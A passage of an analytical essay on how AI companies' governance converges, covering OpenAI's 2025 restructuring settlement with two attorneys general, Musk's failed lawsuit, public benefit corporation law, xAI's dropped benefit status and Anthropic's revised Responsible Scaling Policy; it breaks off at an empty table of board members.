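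The Bolivian lender Caja Los Andes had some success protecting its mission by hiring beginners and training them on the job. An interview question is a much weaker filter, because candidates know which answer Anthropic wants and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One candidate, posting on an anonymous forum, admitted to wanting a sustainable business and thought the interviewer disliked this honest answer. The question may therefore partly select for people willing to give the expected answer.

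Anthropic describes retention as a business risk in its prospectus. Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* quotes the warning that competition for qualified employees is "exceptionally intense" and "has escalated significantly in recent periods". Any company in Anthropic's position would probably tell investors the same, but the warning means investors know that Anthropic must keep paying heavily for people and that a fall in its share price would make its stock less useful for recruiting.

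### Who pulls in which direction

Employees with a lot of stock, much like investors, benefit from unlimited returns and shares they can easily sell. This puts pressure on a company to remove caps on returns and eventually to list its shares. There is little sign that employees want shareholders to elect the board. OpenAI's staff demanded different directors in 2023, but not a different way of choosing them. Anthropic has given its employees limited votes of their own, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees and founders together can overrule the company's trust.

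Researchers who put safety first resist the pressure toward conventional governance, but mainly by changing employers. When they leave a company, the remaining staff are less likely to object to its decisions, and their new employer gains people who are more likely to object. The recruiting market can therefore make AI companies' staffs more different even as it pushes their pay closer together. This helps Anthropic's mission as long as it attracts the cautious researchers, and it weakens OpenAI's.

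*Amoral Drift* considers whether companies could avoid the conflict by granting employees more stock if they meet safety goals and less if accidents occur. Safety is hard to measure, and whoever judged it would have great influence over pay, so the chapter suggests giving that task to an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. Timing is a harder problem, because such awards typically pay out after three years and some dangers may take longer to appear. Researchers asked to wait much longer could join a rival.

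Anthropic's listing may give its early employees more independence. Those who have sold enough stock can afford to oppose a release, or to resign over one. New recruits receive stock at a price that already reflects expectations of rapid growth, so they have more reason to worry about anything that slows the company.

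## Attorneys general, courts and securities law

Investors, executives and employees all stood to gain from a more conventional OpenAI. Its mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the public held no shares and had no part in the funding negotiations. State officials represented the public's interests. DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations that deal often with the state to become more alike, but in this case two attorneys general stopped OpenAI from becoming an ordinary company with a charity attached.

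### Why two states had a say

Shareholders who dislike how a company is run can sell their shares, vote against the directors or sue, but a charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are usually too scattered to go to court. American states therefore leave the policing of charities largely to their attorneys general. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

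Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over OpenAI because it incorporated there in 2015, and California's, Rob Bonta, had authority because it operates in his state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites a state law that makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

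OpenAI's nonprofit had two assets worth protecting: its control of the company and its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. A charity's directors may sell its assets, but not to private investors for less than fair value. State attorneys general could therefore object to both the price and the loss of control.

The timing also gave the attorneys general leverage to keep an unusual board. Investors had set deadlines for OpenAI in order to obtain ordinary shares, and a lawsuit by either state could have made the company miss those deadlines.

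### The reversal of May 2025

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the planned conversion. OpenAI published the plan more than two months later. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the plan, and she coordinated with Bonta.

Critics gave the two offices a legal argument for stopping the original plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone rather than advancing "the private gain of any person", and was never to build AGI. It said the nonprofit's control over how AGI is developed was so important to that purpose that the directors would violate their duty by giving it up. If this is right, no payment to the nonprofit could have made the plan lawful.

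On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to Bonta that many of the legal arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The Delaware Department of Justice says that Jennings and Bonta prompted the reversal, while OpenAI describes its dealings with them as "constructive dialogue". Both descriptions may be accurate. OpenAI's leaders had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge, since sitting directors benefit when outside shareholders cannot replace them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Still, OpenAI publicly abandoned its plan only after talking with both states, and the terms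 they later obtained went well beyond a takeover defense.

The May announcement left the mission with weaker legal protection than before. The old company's operating agreement put the mission above everything else, whereas a PBC's directors only have to balance it against other interests. In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain warned that the nonprofit would choose directors who had no primary duty to its mission.

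### The October 2025 settlement

California signed its memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Delaware announced the next day that it would not object, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the two agreements, and the table follows its comparison of the result with what came before.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
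|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the company | Direct control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Sole right to appoint directors, and approval rights over safety decisions |
| What directors put first | The mission | Nothing; at best they balance | The mission on safety and security; otherwise they balance |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, by one report, and all profits above the caps | Shares, in an amount OpenAI did not announce | 26% of the equity, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
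| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. As long as it holds that stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's approval to change the mission, sell the business or create most kinds of new stock that could vote for directors.

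Shareholders have limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. Even if the dismissal passed, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

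The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, holds the strongest safety power. It can require the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. No ordinary PBC has such a rule. The rule clearly covers the release of a dangerous model, but *Not For Private Gain* called it unfortunate that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

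The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, an earlier statement of principles in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

Each state secured ongoing oversight. Delaware receives advance notice of significant governance changes. California receives 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. It can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. Senior company staff must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must report publicly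 on its mission at least annually. A San Francisco court hears any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

California also protected its own interests. The first commitment in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep both its headquarters in the state, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. These interests were compatible with protecting the mission in this case, but an attorney general more worried about losing a large employer might have asked for less.

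State pressure kept the Foundation in control of OpenAI's board, an unusual arrangement, but also made the board itself look more conventional. The states required a majority of independent directors, conflict-of-interest policies, and audit, pay and nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors, all of which are standard at large listed companies.

### Overseers who sit on both boards

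Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory". He saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he soon returned, so the episode is weak evidence against Weissman's claim.

The bigger problem is that most of the people overseeing the company also sit on its board. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all but one also joined the company's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends company board meetings without a vote.

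Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appears to have met this condition in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined that board alone. California's version is stricter because it requires someone who was already a Foundation director in October 2025 to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, it excludes newcomers like Christiano.

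If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. People who sit on both boards must serve the mission as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must also weigh shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. California requires annual training to help them keep the two roles apart. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

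OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance", and its history gives this reason some support. The directors who dismissed Altman seem to have known too little about the company's daily work to foresee the revolt. A fully separate Foundation board would be more independent but could easily be just as badly informed.

The arrangement also protects the incumbents. Not For Private Gain points out that if most Foundation directors are loyal primarily to the company, the Class N share mainly strengthens them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Self-interested leaders would want roughly this result, but they would have no reason to want a committee that can halt their products and is barred from considering profit when it does so. The states' pressure better explains those terms.

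The committee does not normally decide on releases. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene, and the agreement with the California Attorney General gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. But the details of that right depend on a separate contract and on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when the restructuring closed.

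In practice, the committee's part-time members would have to learn of a danger, understand it and act before the launch date. Not For Private Gain urged the Foundation to give them full-time staff and outside experts. Outsiders may never find out how often the committee uses its power because, as Aprill notes, companies have to disclose very little about how well they are governed.

### The Foundation's wealth

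At the end of 2025 the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The total makes the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

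The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it owned. That comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months and cannot easily spend shares in a private company. In early December 2026, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

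The rights to further shares come from a warrant, a contract that lets the holder acquire stock later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would mean a valuation of about $5 trillion, ignoring dilution. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this deadline would tempt the Foundation to favor speed when the public needed caution, and that the temptation might affect the committee's judgment.

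The old structure had a similar flaw, because the nonprofit collected its share of the profits only if OpenAI earned enough to exceed the caps. But the Foundation now also owns a lot of ordinary stock, so it loses money whenever OpenAI's value falls. If the committee held back a model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the Foundation's equity would shrink by about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The rules forbid the committee to consider such a loss, but its members would know about it.

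### Musk's lawsuit

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI before it restructured. Musk, who had donated $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, long after OpenAI first took investors' money. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jury heard two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Breach of charitable trust means using property given for a charitable purpose in some other way. Musk argued that the for-profit arm had enriched Altman and Brockman at the charity's expense.

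Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status. He also sought damages, which The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion. If he had won on every request, the court would have undone the settlement with the states.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. They repeatedly reminded the jury that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth roughly $200 billion.

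On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that he had three years to bring the case, and that the jurors found he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. Whether Musk had sued in time was the first question on the verdict form, so the jurors did not rule on the allegations themselves.

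The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims as untimely. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judge found substantial evidence for the verdict and suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI thus escaped the most serious threat to its new structure without a ruling that the structure was lawful, so other nonprofits still do not know how far they may go in the same direction. The verdict also shows that lawsuits are poorly suited to challenging a change made in stages, as OpenAI's was over six years. A donor who waits to see whether the early steps are serious may lose the right to object to them. The states are in a better position because OpenAI must notify them before the most important changes.

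### What a stock market listing would require

OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public, which would add obligations under federal securities law. Before listing, an American company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, finances, ownership and risks and attaching its charter and most important contracts. After listing, it must publish audited annual accounts, quarterly reports and prompt notice of major events, and investors can sue if its statements mislead them.

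The SEC reviews whether a company has disclosed enough, not whether it is well governed. Securities law doesn't require that ordinary shareholders elect the board, and Anthropic listed in November 2026 with a prospectus describing a trust that can choose most of the company's directors. OpenAI could therefore keep the Class N share if its investors accepted it.

OpenAI filed an S-1 confidentially in June 2026, which allows the SEC to begin its review before the public sees the details. The company disclosed the filing because it expected a leak, and said it might wait to go public because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

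OpenAI's reasons for waiting to go public have varied. That month The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that advisers were worried about volatile markets and that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, while its losses were widening and Anthropic was overtaking it on revenue. In September Altman ruled out 2026 and gave safety as the reason, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" in an interview quoted in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

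By November, Brockman expected OpenAI to be ready to go public in 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, adds that the company was negotiating to raise about $30 billion privately, at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion. If investors will pay that much, the $1 trillion target no longer explains the delay. Altman's concern about safety may have been sincere, but a company that can still raise such sums privately also has less need to go public soon.

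Some of the groups that had pressed California to intervene then turned to the SEC. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar described a letter from EyesOnOpenAI, their coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations. They want the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it until the company explains its governance risks and what they could cost investors.

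Bracy and Aguilar's main concern is OpenAI's Class N share, which would let the Foundation sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. People with no financial interest in the share price could then choose the directors of a listed company. The Foundation also has authority over "safety and security decisions", which the company's articles do not define. Bracy and Aguilar say that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to list a company it controls. They also report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they do not say what it concerns. The SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from the most highly valued companies, while Bracy and Aguilar are asking for more.

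Bracy and Aguilar's approach carries some risk, although they are not asking OpenAI to abolish the share. A committee that can halt a release regardless of profit is a safeguard from the standpoint of charity law, which protects the public. Investors, whom securities law protects, are likely to see it as a danger to their money. Once OpenAI describes the committee's powers in a prospectus, investors may press for a narrow definition of "safety and security". But publication would also let outsiders judge what the committee can do, and OpenAI would find it harder to let a power lapse unnoticed after describing it to millions of shareholders.

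Shareholders could not force the Foundation to give up its Class N share. The California memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board. The states could argue in court that surrendering control violated the directors' duty to the mission. But the memorandum gives California a right to notice but no veto. If the Foundation agreed to a charter amendment ending its sole right to appoint directors, the attorney general would have as little as 21 days to stop it.

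## How AI organizations copy one another's legal forms and safety policies

Investors made OpenAI drop the cap on their returns, and two attorneys general made it keep its nonprofit in control. There is no public sign that either group asked it to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI defended that choice in May 2025 by calling the PBC "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs" and naming Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as examples. xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation about a year earlier.

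OpenAI's remark seems to reflect mimetic pressure, or imitation under uncertainty. But companies can also adopt the same form independently because they face the same laws, consult similar lawyers or need the same investors.

### Legal forms since 2015

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, both took part in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and Luthien is a small AI safety group.

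The table's entries for OpenAI, Apollo and Luthien come from their own announcements, including Apollo Research (2026) and Luthien. xAI's founding date comes from a Nevada state record, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). The legal forms of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines come from Business Day (2024) and Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*.

| Organization | Date | Legal form | Purpose or reason given |
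|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Delaware nonprofit | Research free of any need to earn a financial return |
| OpenAI | March 2019 | Capped-profit company under the nonprofit | Donations could not pay for enough computing power |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Delaware PBC under the nonprofit | Ordinary stock, and rivals' use of the form |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Delaware PBC, with a trust announced in 2023 | Responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit |
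| xAI | Founded March 2023 | Nevada benefit corporation | A "material positive impact on society and the environment" |
| xAI | By May 2024 | Ordinary Nevada corporation | None announced |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ordinary for-profit company | None reported |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | PBC | None reported |
| Apollo Research | January 2026 | PBC, previously a project under a fiscal sponsor | Growing demand that it would struggle to meet at scale |
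| Luthien | 2026 | Delaware PBC, previously a nonprofit | Its startup program required a for-profit, and grants were slow |

OpenAI exaggerated when it described the public benefit corporation (PBC) as standard. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compared the legal forms of seven leading developers. Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were ordinary for-profit companies or parts of one, and OpenAI still had its capped-profit company. The institute listed xAI as a benefit corporation, but that was out of date, so Anthropic was the only PBC among the seven.

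Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) can move an organization toward or away from ordinary business. A startup that would otherwise be an ordinary corporation takes on an extra duty when it becomes a PBC. OpenAI, Apollo and Luthien started as charities or under a charity's sponsorship, so becoming a PBC moved them toward ordinary business.

Apollo had worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established organization that receives donations and handles legal matters for a smaller project. It left to expand and to build a separate team selling safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Luthien had joined an accelerator, a program that trains and funds startups, which accepted only for-profit companies. It was also waiting for the tax authorities to rule on whether donations to it were deductible. These reasons are commercial and financial rather than imitative, but they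 don't explain why the two groups chose a public benefit corporation (PBC) over an ordinary corporation. METR, another group that tests AI models, has remained a nonprofit.

### What OpenAI took from its rivals

In its first plan for the PBC, in December 2024, OpenAI described the form as one "used by many others", which ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* took to include Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI added that the change would let it raise capital "with conventional terms like others in this space". It therefore planned to have stock like any startup's while taking on a duty to the public like Anthropic's.

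Rivals' example cannot explain why OpenAI removed its profit cap, because investors had set that condition two months earlier. It could explain why OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (PBC) rather than an ordinary corporation, which would also have satisfied the investors. But OpenAI had another good reason to choose a PBC, since the attorneys general were already reviewing its plans and turning a charity's business into a company with no stated mission would have been much harder to defend. Delaware law offers few other ways to combine ordinary stock with a public purpose, so OpenAI's lawyers would probably have suggested a PBC even if no rival had been one.

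Public benefit corporations (PBCs) had become "a known quantity to investors" because Anthropic was one, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). Meyer and Rowan expected organizations with a new structure to have to explain it. Anthropic had already done much of that explaining, which benefited OpenAI.

Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company". A year later, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* still suggested that PBC status might lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock. Any discount was too small to keep the shares from selling above the expected price range that November.

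None of the other companies copied the more restrictive parts of their rivals' structures, such as OpenAI's cap on returns or Anthropic's use of a trust to choose directors. Sutskever's new company has what Business Day calls a "regular for-profit structure", unlike the OpenAI structure that made it possible to remove Altman.

Murati's company went further in protecting its founders. According to press reports, she has a decisive vote on the board, and the founding team's shares carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. Fortune (2025) quoted a prediction that investors would refuse such control over a board, so it would not spread. Anthropic has since given its founders special voting shares. Sutskever and Murati had both seen a nonprofit board dismiss a chief executive and then lose control of the company. Neither has publicly said that this experience shaped how they structured their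 own company, but it would explain their choices better than imitation would.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

A Delaware PBC has few obligations beyond those of any company, apart from its directors' duty to balance three sets of interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires it to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has served the public benefit and the people it affects. The board chooses the goals and the measures of success. No outsider has to check the statement, and the company can keep it from the public unless its charter or bylaws require otherwise.

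The people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Stockholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% of the shares was worth about $17 billion. Anthropic is now listed, and at the offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would have met the $2 million threshold. Many employees own more than that. Going public therefore made Anthropic's duty easier to enforce, but only for stockholders, who also profit when the share price rises.

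The first court ruling on PBC directors' duties, in July 2026, suggests that such a suit would be hard to win. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States, urgently needed cash in January 2025. Two investment funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered more money on terms that let them exchange the old debt for stock, which would raise their share of the company from about 25% to nearly 85%. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round. The funds could also appoint seven directors and veto the hiring or firing of managers. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but three independent directors approved the deal without one.

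In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed the stockholders' suit before trial. Cook relied on a safe harbor in the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute that protects directors if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook interpreted the last condition to mean that the company must not give something away for practically nothing, and MPower had received money it badly needed.

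The stockholders accepted that the three directors were independent. They complained that the committee's adviser had not looked hard enough for a better offer, but that complaint concerned only their own financial interests. Cook wrote that to show the directors were uninformed, the stockholders needed facts about all the interests that a PBC must balance. The stockholders later argued that the directors had not balanced those interests at all, but they had never used their right to request the company's records, and Cook would not infer neglect from a lack of evidence.

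The case did not test what would happen to directors who ignored the public benefit completely. Stockholders who could prove this with board papers might do better. But Simmerman and colleagues conclude that a PBC board should have "significant protection and flexibility" if it is informed, disinterested and has a rational purpose. At an AI company, this would protect directors who held back a profitable model as much as directors who released one after reading worrying test results. MPower's deal also shows that a PBC's investors can take over its board as easily as an ordinary company's investors can.

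Weiss (2026) argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that ordinary directors already have most of this freedom. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors can plausibly justify as good for shareholders in the long run, and startup investors seldom sue because a reputation for suing would hurt them. If he is right, the PBC matters mainly when directors want to give up a profitable product permanently for the public's sake, which an ordinary board could not openly do.

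Weiss also warns that unusual structures may drive away the money and talent a company needs. That may be true of a cap on returns, which limits what investors can earn. A PBC takes very little from them, which is probably one reason the form spread while the cap did not.

### xAI's unannounced exit

When xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, it adopted a legal form similar to Anthropic's. The Decoder described the move as mirroring OpenAI too, but OpenAI was then a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. On paper, Nevada's version was stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder reported that Nevada required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. According to the Future of Life Institute, Nevada's attorney general can also sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, which Delaware's cannot do.

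By May 2024 xAI had given up its benefit corporation status, and with it a legal commitment to the public, without announcing the change or a reason. Fan and Nguyen cite a report from the end of that month that xAI had raised $6 billion, so the timing would fit a demand from investors. But investors have put much larger sums into Anthropic and OpenAI as public benefit corporations, and no published terms show that xAI's investors cared about its legal status. The company may have wanted to avoid the yearly assessment. Musk sued OpenAI the same year, alleging that it had betrayed its own commitment to the public.

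xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation more than a year before the change became widely known. OpenAI, Fortune and the Future of Life Institute all still described it as one in 2025, and OpenAI cited it as a model. Organizations that copy others can therefore rely on outdated beliefs about what those others are doing. The mistake also shows how little outsiders see of whether a benefit corporation is meeting its duties, since nobody seems to have noticed the absence of xAI's reports.

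### How Anthropic's safety policy spread

Safety policies are easier to copy than legal forms, because a company can adopt one without asking its shareholders or changing its charter. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then rules for catastrophic risks. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. If it could not prepare them in time, it would pause development and release (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

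Anthropic wanted its rivals to follow its lead on safety policy. It believed that the management of AI risk should be "exportable" (Anthropic) and hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies competed to improve their safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

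The order of events and the similar design support Anthropic's claim that others followed its lead, though Anthropic has an interest in making that claim. All three companies also faced the kind of uncertainty that DiMaggio and Powell thought encourages imitation, since nobody had a proven way to manage these risks.

Governments, however, were also pushing developers to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to do so before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and Google DeepMind had released its own days earlier. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would therefore probably have written some policy without Anthropic's example, so copying better explains the form of their policies than their existence.

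Since then, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. GovAI describes the companies' voluntary policies as a foundation for these rules. Anthropic had hoped for such rules because a law also binds companies that would never have followed its example. A developer that publishes its first framework now may just be obeying the law, so later adoptions are poor evidence of imitation.

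### Promises that depend on competitors

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version that no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a later revision, attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

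Anthropic also gave other reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge without clearly being dangerous. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, a RAND report had found that protecting a model from the world's most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

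Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic promises to follow them, or to match its rivals, only in certain situations. Two of the promises below concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

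| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that its risks are contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
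| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards is a written commitment to imitate. Neither this promise nor Anthropic's other commitments cover the situation the company seems most worried about, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from matching the careful ones, and in that case it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

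Competition explains this revision better than imitation does. Anthropic argued that things could get worse if it alone kept its old promise, not that rivals had found a better policy. OpenAI had already made an exception for rivals' behavior in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But Anthropic may not have copied OpenAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

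The Pentagon probably did not cause Anthropic to rewrite its safety policy, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum on the day the new policy appeared. A complete rewrite takes far longer than a day, and the dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, which Anthropic restricts through other rules.

Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. The employee replies in the post that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding. Both accounts are largely right. Anthropic followed its rules, but a promise that a company may withdraw when competition becomes difficult offers little protection when it is most needed.

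Anthropic weakened its promise publicly, before reaching the levels at which it expected to have trouble keeping it. It also agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. So far, the revision has not been a case of decoupling, in which a company that wants only to look responsible keeps a strict promise on paper and quietly ignores it in practice.

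The chief executive and the official in charge of Anthropic's safety policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust therefore had no veto over the revision. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers must not get all their income from Anthropic and similar companies. This condition may become harder to meet as evaluators turn into businesses.

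## Directors, trustees and professional norms

Anthropic's trustees can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, but trustees who have never worked on AI safety may not recognize a report that needs one. They may still be better than a researcher at standing up to a chief executive. The choice of directors and trustees therefore matters, and normative pressure should be easiest to see in that choice.

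DiMaggio and Powell thought this pressure worked largely through hiring. Organizations fill senior posts from a small pool of people with similar careers, who set up the committees and consult the lawyers they are used to. When a seat becomes vacant, they look for someone whose record they know how to judge, usually one like their own. An organization can become conventional this way even if no investor asks it to.

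If this happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, we would expect their directors and trustees to increasingly have careers like those of directors at any large company, and to have joined before the legal structure changed.

### OpenAI's directors

In early November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. Of the three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked on AI policy and safety at a Georgetown University research center. Only D'Angelo kept his seat through the crisis that followed Altman's dismissal.

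By March 2024, OpenAI's board had seven members, listed in NTD's *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI’s Board of Directors Amid Reshuffle*. OpenAI (2024) said the three newest outside directors had experience in "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments".

The table sorts the directors by main background. The last column shows the Foundation's board, assuming that none of the eight directors OpenAI listed, or the three it later added in 2026, has left.

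| Main background | Early November 2023 | March 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
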